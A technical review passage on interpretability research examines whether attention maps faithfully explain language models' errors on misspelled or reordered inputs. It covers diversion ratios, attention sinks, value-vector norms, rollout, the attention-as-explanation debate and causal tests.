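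Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues call the fragments "attention attractors" because the diversion ratio is often higher than the fraction of tokens that are corrupted. But the ratio includes attention the words would have received if spelled correctly. A separate experiment of theirs, with character swaps at r = 0.1, gives an idea of how much. The fragments received 0.121 of the attention mass, compared with a corresponding level of 0.079 in the clean run, so about two thirds of that attention was there before the typos.

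In the same figures, the rest of the prompt's share of attention fell only from 0.921 to 0.879, a relative drop of less than 5%. If all intact words lost attention in proportion, a word like "increased" would go from a weight of 0.100 to about 0.095, far from the complete loss that Gan and colleagues depict. A few important words could still have lost much more, but the diversion ratio wouldn't show this because it groups all intact words together.

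The ratio varies more between models than between types of typo. Qwen3.5-9B's ratio is about three times Llama-3.1-8B's, and the order from highest to lowest (Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Llama) is the same in every column of the table. Gemma-2-9B has a higher ratio than Mistral-7B even though its vocabulary is nearly eight times as large, and a larger vocabulary might be expected to split misspelled words into fewer pieces and so reduce the effect. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the difference may come from the text used to build each tokenizer, since one built mainly from English may split a misspelled English word differently from one built from many languages. Qwen's figure is hard to compare with the others because the average leaves out its Gated DeltaNet layers. This doesn't affect the order of the other three models.

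In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, attention to the fragments is highest in layers 11 to 15 and again in layers 30 to 32, a clear pattern that averaging over layers hides. Both peaks appear on all four datasets, though they are higher on BoolQ and HellaSwag than on GSM8K and PIQA. In Qwen3.5-9B, the ratio is generally higher towards the last layers. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues interpret the middle peak as a sign that typos disturb how the model combines information from its context, and the late peak as a sign that they disturb how it gets from there to an answer. This reading is plausible, but it relies on common ideas about what middle and late layers do, because the peaks show only where attention to the fragments is highest.

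### A question whose answer changed from 14 to 4

In one example from Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues' paper, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 14 to a clean GSM8K problem, with attention in layers 12 to 15 concentrated on names, ages and words that specify the calculation. Keyboard noise at r = 0.1 lengthened the question from 48 tokens to 63. Fragments of the misspelled words then received 67% of the attention mass in the same layers, and the model answered 4, a number it had copied from the question.

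The average diversion ratio for the same model, kind of typo and typo rate is 0.077, so the example is almost nine times as high. Part of the difference comes from the choice of layers, since layers 12 to 15 lie within Llama's middle peak. But an average of 0.077 over 32 layers adds up to about 2.46, so these four layers could average at most 0.62, even if the fragments received no attention in the other 28. The example question must therefore be well above average even for these layers, unless the authors calculated its percentage differently.

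They describe the remaining 33% as going to "task-relevant tokens", which leaves nothing for punctuation, minor words or the markers that begin a prompt. They may have excluded such tokens before calculating the percentages, which would make the fragments' share higher than in the overall measure.

The typos in this question also added 15 tokens, which is unusually many. In a sample of 500 GSM8K questions, keyboard noise at the same rate increased the average length by only three tokens, from 59 to 62. A 48-token question has perhaps 40 words, so a rate of 0.1 means about four typos, each adding nearly four tokens on average. Most misspelled words split into far fewer pieces than that. The example shows that fragments can dominate attention in some layers, but it is a poor guide to what a typical typo does.

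### Reordered tables

Researchers also interpret attention maps in this way when the input contains no typos. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, searched for ways to rearrange a table's rows and columns so that a model would answer questions about it wrongly. In their illustrated example, the model is asked which Australian sports competition in a table had the largest average match attendance. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the State of Origin series, with 62,202. After the rearrangement, it copied out a garbled version of the table and ended with "62". For each cell, Dong and colleagues added up the attention from the answer's tokens in the middle layers. The weight on the correct competition's cell fell from 0.0149 to 0.0032 and the weight on its attendance figure from 0.0082 to 0.0025, while cells in unrelated rows gained weight. They conclude that the new layout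 had misdirected the model's search for evidence. However, the two maps cover different answers. The first answer discusses the winning row, whereas much of the second consists of other rows, and a model would be expected to attend to a row while copying it. Some of the shift may therefore reflect what the model was writing, and the maps can't show whether the misplaced attention came before the mistake or resulted from it.

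### Towards the misspelled word or away from it?

Published accounts disagree about whether a misspelled word gains or loses attention. In Gan and colleagues' map, it loses attention to irrelevant but correctly spelled words. In measurements by Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues, misspelled words gain attention and the rest of the prompt loses it. The map of "Qetermine" shows sensitivity, so it isn't direct evidence about attention weights, although it appears to support the second account.

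The attention weights in a row add up to 1, so both accounts can't be true of the same row, counted in the same way. In both accounts, correctly spelled words needed for the answer lose attention, but the accounts differ on what gains it.

The difference would affect how to fix the problem. If Gan and colleagues are right, a repair should direct more attention to the misspelled word, which still carries most of its meaning, whereas the obvious repair on Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues' account is to direct less attention to it.

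Gan and colleagues used only the last layer, but that may not explain their result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last layers are among those where the fragments receive the most attention, so a map of its last layer should be more likely than most to show a misspelled word gaining attention. Gemma-7B may behave differently, but nobody has published its diversion ratio for each layer. This one question may also have been an exception, because the ratio can rise on average and still fall for many prompts.

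Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues have more evidence than Gan and colleagues. They found the same pattern in four models, with two kinds of typo and at four rates, whereas Gan and colleagues base their account on one question. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because when "muxh" splits into two fragments, each can receive less attention than "much" did while the two together receive more.

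## How much of the measured shift depends on the method of measurement?

A typo can raise or lower the measured attention to a word even if the word matches the model's queries as well as before. The result depends partly on how the researcher counts the word's fragments, and partly on which rows, heads and layers the measurement includes.

### Counting a word or its fragments

In the earlier example, a key word with a logit of 2 had an attention weight of 0.40 alongside four other tokens, each with a logit of 1. Suppose a typo splits the word into two fragments that each keep the logit of 2. Each fragment then gets a weight of 7.39 / (2 × 7.39 + 4 × 2.72), or about 0.29. The word's total weight rises from 0.40 to 0.58, and the weight of each of the other four tokens falls from 0.15 to 0.11, even though no logit has changed.

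A map with one column per token would make the word appear to have lost attention. Its two columns each show 0.29, which is less than the original 0.40, even though they add up to 0.58.

If the fragments match the query less well and have logits of 1.2 each, each fragment gets 0.19, less than half the word's original weight. Their total is 0.38, almost the same as before, so the large loss appears only in the token-by-token map.

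If a word with attention weight w splits into K fragments that each keep the word's logit, their combined attention weight is Kw / (1 + (K − 1)w). When w is small, this is nearly K times the original weight. For example, a word with a weight of 0.010 that splits into three fragments ends up with a total of 0.029.

This could explain why the published maps disagree about whether a misspelled word loses attention, as Gan and colleagues report, or gains it, as Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues report. Gan and colleagues say their map shows the attention to "all the words", but there are several ways to get one number per word from its fragments. Adding the weights in the first example gives 0.58, whereas averaging them gives 0.29. Nobody has redrawn the map both ways, so this explanation remains a guess. It would also explain only part of the map, because splitting one word can't by itself move attention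 from "increased" to "the house".

### How much attention the words had before

In their experiment on restoring attention, Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues copied attention logits from a clean run into a corrupted one and had to correct for fragment counting. They gave each fragment the logit of the clean token it had replaced, minus log K, where K is the number of fragments that share that clean token. With two fragments, log 2 is about 0.69, so a logit of 2 becomes 1.31. Each fragment in the example then gets a weight of 0.20, and the total is 0.40 again.

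To check the correction, they measured the attention mass on the affected positions in four conditions:

| Condition | Attention mass |
|---|---|
| Clean run | 0.079 |
| Corrupted run | 0.121 |
| Corrupted run with clean logits, corrected | 0.089 |
| Corrupted run with clean logits, not corrected | 0.145 |

The raw diversion ratio in the corrupted run is 0.121, but about two thirds of that attention was there before the typos. The actual shift is 0.042, so the raw ratio overstates it almost threefold. The corrected condition comes close to the clean level but doesn't reach it, probably because the two token sequences don't line up perfectly.

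The uncorrected condition was included only to show that the correction was necessary, but it also helps explain the shift. Every fragment in that condition has the full logit of the token it replaced, so splitting alone would produce roughly 0.145. The real corrupted run was lower, at 0.121. This suggests that, on average, the fragments matched the model's queries somewhat less well than the intact words did, and that attention to the misspelled words rose only because they had more tokens. That fits poorly with the description of fragments as "attention attractors", although these figures are averages, and some fragments in some heads may still attract unusual attention.

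The table of diversion ratios for the four models doesn't include the ratios for correctly spelled text, so Qwen3.5-9B's ratio of 0.307 under character swaps might reflect a large increase or a small one.

### Rows, heads and layers

A diversion ratio also depends on which query positions it covers, which Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues' definition does not specify. In a 60-token question where every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, each token gets 1/60, or about 0.017, of the attention in the last row. Averaged over all rows, the token at position 10 gets 0.031 and the token at position 50 gets 0.003, because the causal mask allows only 11 rows to attend to the later token. A typo near the start would therefore count about nine times as much as one near the end, even though every row spreads its attention evenly. Comparing each word with itself in the clean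 run removes most of this effect, but comparing one corrupted prompt with another does not.

Measuring at each reasoning step has a similar problem. After a model has written 150 tokens of working below a 60-token question, attention spread evenly across all tokens would put only 29% on the question, with or without typos. The steps may also differ between the two runs by then. A researcher can avoid this by feeding both runs the same correct working and comparing them at matching tokens, such as the one just before "150%". This isolates the typo's effect on attention at that step, but it does not show what happened while the model was writing its wrong answer.

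Averaging over heads can make a change in one head look like a change in most of them. Suppose that 15 of 16 heads give "increased" a weight of 0.02 in both versions of a question, while the weight in the remaining head drops from 0.80 to 0.01. The average falls by more than 70%, from 0.069 to 0.019. Averaging can also hide a change completely, for example if one head's weight on a word falls by 0.40 and another's rises by 0.40.

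The choice of layer matters for the same reason, so Gan and colleagues' attention weights from a single layer aren't comparable with Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues' averages over all layers.

### Attention sinks

In most language models, the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, receives the most attention. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) traces sinks to the softmax function, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the causal mask makes the first token a natural sink, because every later position can attend to it and it never receives information from any other token.

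Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they stop information from different tokens from mixing too much. They tested this in Gemma-7B, probably the model behind Gan and colleagues' map, by changing one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best". The change affected the model's internal representations of other tokens much more when they left out the marker at the beginning of the text. A typo experiment that omits this marker may therefore lead researchers to overestimate how far the effects normally spread.

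Sinks can also make irrelevant words appear to gain attention. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma-7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. A hypothetical head that responds to "much" in a similar way might, with the clean question, give 0.60 of its attention to "much", 0.30 to the first token and 0.10 to everything else. If the typo stops it from responding, it might give 0.02 to the fragments, 0.90 to the first token and 0.08 to everything else.

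If a map leaves out the first token and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, the share of "much" falls from 0.86 to 0.20, while the share of the other words rises from 0.14 to 0.80. The attention actually went to the sink, and the weight on the other words fell slightly, but the map makes it look as though attention moved to irrelevant words. There is no evidence that this happened in Gan and colleagues' map, but it can't be ruled out from a map that doesn't show the first token.

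Keeping the sink in the calculation causes a different problem, because its size varies between models. Barbero and colleagues found that the first token receives an average weight of at least 0.8 in 46% of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. In the 8B model, at least about 37% of all attention therefore goes to the first token (0.46 × 0.8). A larger model in this family could have a lower diversion ratio simply because less attention is left for the other tokens.

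The same effect may explain part of the gap between Qwen3.5-9B and the other models. According to its model card, only 8 of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers use softmax attention, and those 8 also contain gates. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without gates that multiply the output of attention by numbers between 0 and 1. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of the attention without gates and 4.8% with them, which left about 1.8 times as much for all other tokens, including any fragments. Qwen's diversion ratio is about three times Llama's, so the lack of a sink could account for a good part of the difference if Qwen's gates work as they did in that experiment. Nobody has measured this directly.

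The middle-layer peak that Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B might also appear for the same words spelled correctly. Barbero and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers of the Llama models tend to have weaker attention sinks, so ordinary tokens of all kinds probably receive more attention there.

Sinks can also strengthen the case for a shift when the diversion ratio is compared with the fraction of corrupted tokens, as Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues do. If half of all attention goes to the first token and the rest is split equally, fragments that make up 10% of the tokens would get only about 5% of the attention. A ratio of 10% would then be twice the expected share. Comparing with the clean run is still better, because important words may receive more than an equal share even when spelled correctly.

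Excluding the first token may not solve the problem. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated tokens can also receive large amounts of attention, through a mechanism similar to the one behind the first-token sink. Excluding the first token may also discard information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds information about the whole input that influences what the model writes. Reporting results both with and without the first token is safer.

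### Large weights on small vectors

An attention weight is only one of two factors that determine how much a token contributes to a head's output. The other is the vector that the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the product:

‖α f(x)‖

Here α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's value vector after it is transformed by the head's output matrix. If a word has a weight of 0.40 and a vector of length 0.5, the product αf(x) has length 0.2. For a fragment with a weight of 0.10 and a vector of length 4, the product has length 0.4, so the fragment contributes twice as much.

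Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, using 992 Wikipedia passages. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. The marker that separates two passages received very large weights but contributed little because its vectors were so short. Its weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69 across heads and positions, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. Barbero and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma-7B's apostrophe head, where the first token had the shortest value vector. A head can therefore put nearly all its attention on a sink while adding almost nothing to the residual stream.

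The result most relevant to misspelled words may be that common words in BERT tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while attention weights showed almost no relation to word frequency. Fragments such as "xh" are rare, so if the pattern also holds for them in current language models, attention weights understate their contribution, and the real diversion could be larger than the diversion ratio suggests. This would counteract the fragment-counting effect, which makes the shift look larger than it is. Neither Gan and colleagues nor Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues weighted their measurements by vector length, so the size of either effect on their results is unknown.

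Even ‖α f(x)‖ is incomplete, because it measures each vector separately, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out when added. It also misses the effect of the gate in a gated model, which scales the head's output after the weighted average. In Qiu and colleagues' most effective design, the average gate score was 0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gate removed most of the output at a typical position.

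### Information that has already moved

The weights in one layer also don't show where the information at each position originally came from, since an earlier layer may have copied information about "increased" into the position of "house". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout to trace attention back to the original tokens. It has three steps:

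1. Average the attention tables of all heads in each layer.
2. Replace each averaged table W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This accounts for the residual stream, which carries each position's own information forward.
3. Multiply the tables together, from the first layer up to the layer of interest.

For example, a two-layer model might have these attention weights. In the first layer, "house" attends to "increased" with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4, while the last token of the prompt attends only to itself. In the second layer, the last token attends to "house" with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2. After step 2, the link from "house" to "increased" is 0.3 and the link from the last token to "house" is 0.4. The product of these links is 0.12, so rollout assigns "increased" 12% of the last token's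 total attention, although the second layer's map shows no attention from the last token to "increased".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the prediction changed. Raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these importance scores in the first layer, but only between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five. Rollout reached 0.71 in the last layer. This is a reason to be cautious about Gan and colleagues' map, which shows raw weights from a model's last layer. But rollout had a much smaller advantage in a second test, on a model that classifies film reviews. There, both methods correlated only weakly, at 0.13 or less, with a gradient-based measure of importance.

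Rollout also needs to be adapted for models that write text. Abnar and Zuidema used models without a causal mask, and they warn that the mask would bias the results towards early tokens. Sinks make this bias much worse. If every position gives half of its attention to the first token, then after step 2, each layer moves a quarter of the share remaining on other tokens to the first token. After 32 layers, the share left for all other tokens is 0.75³², or about 0.01%. A rollout map of such a model would show almost nothing but the sink, with or without typos.

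Attention rollout also ignores value vectors and feed-forward networks, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not as an exact account of how the model's internal states change.

Saliency methods work back from the output to the input, so they don't need to combine attention tables. One of them multiplies the gradient at each token by the token's embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish this sum from the length of the gradient alone, which is what Kaijie Zhu and colleagues' maps show. The length measures how much the output would change if the embedding changed, while the sum estimates how much the actual embedding contributed. Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods for finding which words mattered,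 but note that these methods can also be unreliable.

### What a sound comparison would report

For open models, a researcher can get most of the necessary measurements from the same two runs that produce an ordinary before-and-after map. A sound comparison would report:

- **Word totals.** The attention mass on each word, added up over its fragments, together with the number of fragments and the mass that splitting alone would produce.
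- **Clean levels.** The mass on the same words in the clean prompt, for every layer and model, so that readers can see the increase itself.
- **Query positions.** Results for the end of the prompt and for the points in the working where the model uses each fact, with the same written steps in both runs.
- **Individual heads.** The spread across heads and layers as well as the average.
- **The sink.** The share of attention on the first token, and the results with and without it.
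- **Contributions.** Weights multiplied by the length of the transformed value vectors, and by the gates if the model has them.
- **A second method.** Saliency scores for the same words, which cover the whole path from input to output.
- **Ordinary prompts.** The same figures for many questions chosen without regard to the answer, including those that the model still gets right.

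## When does an attention weight explain an answer?

Even if measurements confirm that attention to the key words fell after a typo, the drop may not have caused the wrong answer. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Most of the early experiments used models much simpler than today's.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it reflects what caused the model's output. A person who overlooked "increased" and "by 150%" would get the question about the house wrong, so an attention map in which those words get less weight offers a plausible explanation of the model's mistake. That explanation may not be faithful, because the model may have failed for some other reason.

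A common way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to remove whatever it marks as important. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of the field, performance should then fall in proportion to how important the removed parts were marked. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions. The importance scores must predict the effects of interventions within a set tolerance, and the interventions must put the model in states that its training covered. If the second condition isn't met, a model might fail after losing a word only because the remaining text is unlike its training data.

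### The dispute over simple classifiers

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied models with a single attention layer, most of them text classifiers. In the main design, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions, so the vector at each word already reflects the words around it. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

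Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews the average τ was 0.37, so about 69% of word pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the model's recurrent network with a simple layer that processed each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. The low values probably arose because the recurrent network had mixed information between words before the attention layer.

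Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model gave a large weight to "waste" and predicted 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights among the words typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. When they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, the attention moved to words such as "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. They found such alternative weights for many texts. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the weights there did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

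In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. Their main models assigned a weight to each sentence of a review or an online question, usually ten or fewer. Zeroing the highest weight changed the model's decision more often than zeroing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither changed it. One reason may be that a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

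They then removed items one at a time, in order of either attention or gradient, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention order did about as well as gradient order or better.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objects that Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those weights. It also argues that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. The paper proposes four tests, which Wiegreffe and Pinter ran on classifiers like those of Jain and Wallace. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

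1. They forced the model to give every word the same weight. On news articles the score barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could explain little there. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
2. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied a lot on records without a diabetes diagnosis, which made the alternatives that Jain and Wallace had found there less remarkable.
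3. They gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes records it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
4. They trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews it scored 0.906, about the same as the original, although its attention differed by an average of 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. Weights from models trained in this way were mostly poor guides for the simpler model.

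Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. They find support for attention maps as plausible accounts of a prediction, but advise caution about treating a map as the only faithful one.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The fourth test confirms that models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention. The third shows that learned attention weights contain information about which words matter for a task, but a model could learn such weights without depending on them for a particular answer. The claim about misspellings is about what causes particular wrong answers, so it must meet the stricter standard of faithfulness.

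Bastings and Filippova prefer saliency methods because the person who wants an explanation is usually a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most. Critics of attention also used gradients to judge it, which is a reason to use gradients directly.

Agreement with gradients is a weak test, however. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes Neely and colleagues' objection that the test assumes one of the two methods is nearly ideal. They found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. Jain and Wallace didn't treat gradients as the truth either. The experiments that changed or removed weights are therefore better evidence against attention as an explanation than the low values of τ.

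### What carries over to language models

The mixing of information between words is a bigger problem in large language models than in these classifiers, because a recurrent classifier mixes information before its single attention layer, while Gemma-7B mixes it again in each of its 28 layers. Gemma-7B also has 448 attention heads instead of one set of weights, so more attention patterns could produce the same answer, though the 2019 experiments didn't test this.

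The finding that attention often hardly matters is the one that applies least to transformers. A recurrent network can pass information between words without attention, but in a standard transformer, information about "150%" can reach the position where the model writes its answer only through attention. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Vashishth and colleagues in which equal attention weights made machine translation much worse, while random weights barely affected text classification. Arithmetic problems are probably more like translation, because a number often appears only once and can't be inferred from the rest of the question.

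Language models also need a different measure of success from classifiers. A classifier with five or ten categories often gives the same output after a sentence is removed from its input. A language model's next token is one of thousands of possibilities, and Serrano and Smith warn that almost anything might change it. Tests on language models therefore often measure how much the probability of the original text falls.

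### Tests on language models

The best recent case for attention as an explanation comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They blocked random parts of a prompt and measured how much less likely the model's original response became. They then learned how much to rely on each head when predicting these effects from attention weights. The learned combination did about as well as methods that test many removals for each new prompt. A plain average over heads did much worse, especially for the small model Phi-3.5-mini. Gan and colleagues' map is also a plain average, over 16 heads. Attention weights can thus contain a good deal of information about what a model uses, but finding it took about 64,000 runs of the model on altered prompts.

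Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding which earlier sentences a reasoning step depends on in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For each method, they removed the sentences it ranked highest and measured how much less likely the step became. On GSM8K problems, a method that set attention weights to zero in one layer scored 107 for a reasoning model based on Llama, compared with 231 for a method that removed the text itself. In the other three models, the attention method's score was between 35% and 47% of the text-removal score. The comparison somewhat favors text removal, because the test also removes text. The attention method also bypassed most of the network to save computing time.

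In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the attention on them by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B did not improve. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones. Llama-3.2-3B seemed to get worse, though this is based on only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information stored at their positions rather than the amount of attention they receive. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back. Extra attention to commas may also matter less than lost attention to a number.

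They also argue that how quickly attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model recalls facts. Their own figures fit that argument poorly. Between a distance of five tokens and a distance of 80, attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B, 90% in Llama-3.2-1B and 92% in GPT-2. In a recall test at 80 tokens, the models succeeded in 84%, 58.5% and 10% of trials, respectively. The models whose attention faded more recalled less, as one would expect if fading attention harmed recall, but three models that differ in many other ways can't establish that it does.

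Other studies have found that some inputs strongly affect the output despite receiving little attention, while others receive a lot of attention but have little effect. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies activation patching to a transformer trained on a number theory problem, with inputs labelled by whole numbers. Activation patching replaces an internal value from one run with the corresponding value from another to see how the output changes. The input for 31 had the largest effect, yet its attention weight was below 0.01 in the head the paper reports. The input for 11 was among the most attended but wasn't among the ten with the largest effects.

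*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measured attention much as Gan and colleagues did, by averaging over the heads of one late layer. The researchers inserted different messages into a model's context and recorded whether its behaviour changed. Only one message had an effect, and it was not the one that received the most attention, though the comparison covers just 36 cases. Attention was highest for the messages with the most surprising wording. Misspellings are surprising too, so high attention to them needs careful interpretation.

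*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes work by Voita and colleagues, who found that attention heads with large weights on neighbouring words were among the least important. They also found that heads that attended to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs. If this also holds for fragments of misspelled words, the heads that matter most after a typo may have low average weights.

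Researchers now often combine attention with other evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) scores a token by multiplying the effect of patching a head, the head's attention weight on the token and the length of the token's value vector. If the value vectors have length 1, a head with a weight of 0.60 on "increased" and a patching effect of 0.01 would give the word a score of 0.006. A head with a weight of 0.10 and an effect of 0.30 would give it 0.030, five times as much.

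Others follow Bastings and Filippova's advice and trace the output back to the input. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) does this for failures on benchmarks that include MATH, using a method that passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. Such a method could estimate how much "by 150%" contributed to the answer with and without the typo. Its results would need testing as well, because attribution methods can spread their scores very differently over the same text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore compares methods only after adjusting them to keep the same expected amount of information.

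### The argument from a before-and-after map

The argument that lost attention causes reasoning errors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the clean run, the key words received substantial attention.
2. In the corrupted run, they received less.
3. The model answered correctly in the clean run and wrongly in the corrupted run.
4. Therefore, the loss of attention caused the wrong answer.

To test the first premise, a researcher has to pick the key words without looking at the attention map. Otherwise, they could label whichever words lost attention as "key". One option is to delete each word from the clean question and see which deletions change the answer. The premise also has to concern attention in heads and at positions that affect the answer, because a weight can be large in a head that has no effect on the answer.

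The second premise holds only if attention falls by more than ordinary variation. To measure that variation, a researcher could adapt Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with eight random starts. Instead of changing the random start, the researcher would reword the question harmlessly, perhaps by changing "house" to "boat", and measure how far attention moves.

The third premise seems the easiest to check, but the check has to show that the typo caused the answer to change. Hu and colleagues saw some answers switch between right and wrong when they ran identical questions twice, so comparing one run with the typo to one without it isn't quite enough.

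Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the model would have answered the corrupted question correctly had its attention not shifted. An attention map can't show this, and at least four other explanations are consistent with the same map.

A typo can damage a word's content as well as reduce the attention it gets. Suppose the model answers correctly only if a head passes on a signal of at least 0.30 that the value rose, and the signal is the attention weight on "increased" times the strength of the word's content. In the clean run, the weight is 0.40 and the strength is 1.0, so the signal is 0.40. A typo in "increased" then halves the weight to 0.20. If it also lowers the strength to 0.9, the signal drops to 0.18 and the answer is wrong, but restoring the weight would raise the signal to 0.36 and correct the answer. If the strength instead drops to 0.5, restoring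 the weight raises the signal only to 0.20, and the answer stays wrong. The attention map is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether restoring the weight would correct the answer.

The typo may also have changed the question, for instance by altering a number. The model may then attend to the right words, calculate correctly and still be marked wrong. Attention may shift too, because the new number can require different steps.

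The attention shift and the error may also have a common cause. The fragments of a misspelled word can disturb the feed-forward networks, which help produce the answer, as well as the queries and keys in later layers, which determine the attention weights. The error can also come before the shift, because a model that has started the wrong calculation will probably attend to the words used in that calculation.

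Finally, the same shift may also be common when the answer stays right, which an attention map of one failed question can't show. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, then gets 20 of them wrong when key words are misspelled, and attention moves away from the key words in 18 of those 20. If attention also moves away in 68 of the 80 questions the model still answers correctly, then it gets 21% of the questions with a shift wrong, compared with 14% of those without one, so the shift only weakly predicts errors. If attention moves away in only 8 of the 80, the figures are 69% and 3%.

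### Evidence that could support the conclusion

Two kinds of evidence could strengthen the argument, and Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues have gathered both. One is a comparison across many questions, which can show whether larger shifts in attention go with more wrong answers. It has to include questions the model still gets right, and it should allow for the number of typos, the number of fragments and the difficulty of the question, since each could affect both attention and accuracy. Testing each question with several sets of typos would keep its difficulty constant. A strong association would rule out that the shift is equally common in right and wrong answers, but damaged content could still cause both the shift and the errors.

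Forcing the clean run's attention weights onto the corrupted run can test the causal claim more directly. The researcher should check that attention moved at the positions that matter, which Dangal and Shakya checked only at short range. A control with equally large but random changes to the weights would show whether the clean pattern itself helps.

Bastings and Filippova mention an objection to all such experiments. Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can change attention in a neural network while keeping everything else the same. New attention weights in one layer do change the input to the next, and therefore the values there. Restoring attention in every layer can thus repair some of the damaged content too, so the result may overstate the role of attention. Restoring one layer at a time, or holding the values fixed, would reduce this problem.

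The reverse experiment forces the corrupted weights onto a model that is reading the clean question, to test whether the shift in attention alone is enough to cause an error. In the example where the content's strength drops to 0.5, the loss of attention would have been enough, because clean content with the corrupted weight of 0.20 gives a signal of only 0.20. Restoring attention doesn't help in that example, so that test alone might suggest that attention was irrelevant.

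## Why do models attend to misspelled fragments?

A fragment such as "xh" carries little meaning alone. To read "muxh" as "much", a language model has to combine the information at "mu" and "xh", and in a standard transformer only attention can move information between positions. Some of the attention that fragments receive may therefore help the model recover the intended word.

### How models merge the pieces of a word

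Language models need to merge word fragments even in correctly spelled text, because tokenizers split many rare words into pieces. Merging these pieces into one representation of the whole word is called detokenization. It generally happens at the word's last token, the only one that can attend to all the others under the causal mask.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer of Llama2-7B, they checked which token in the vocabulary had the embedding closest to the vector at the last piece. In the best layer, about halfway through the model, the closest was the original word's token for more than 80% of the words.

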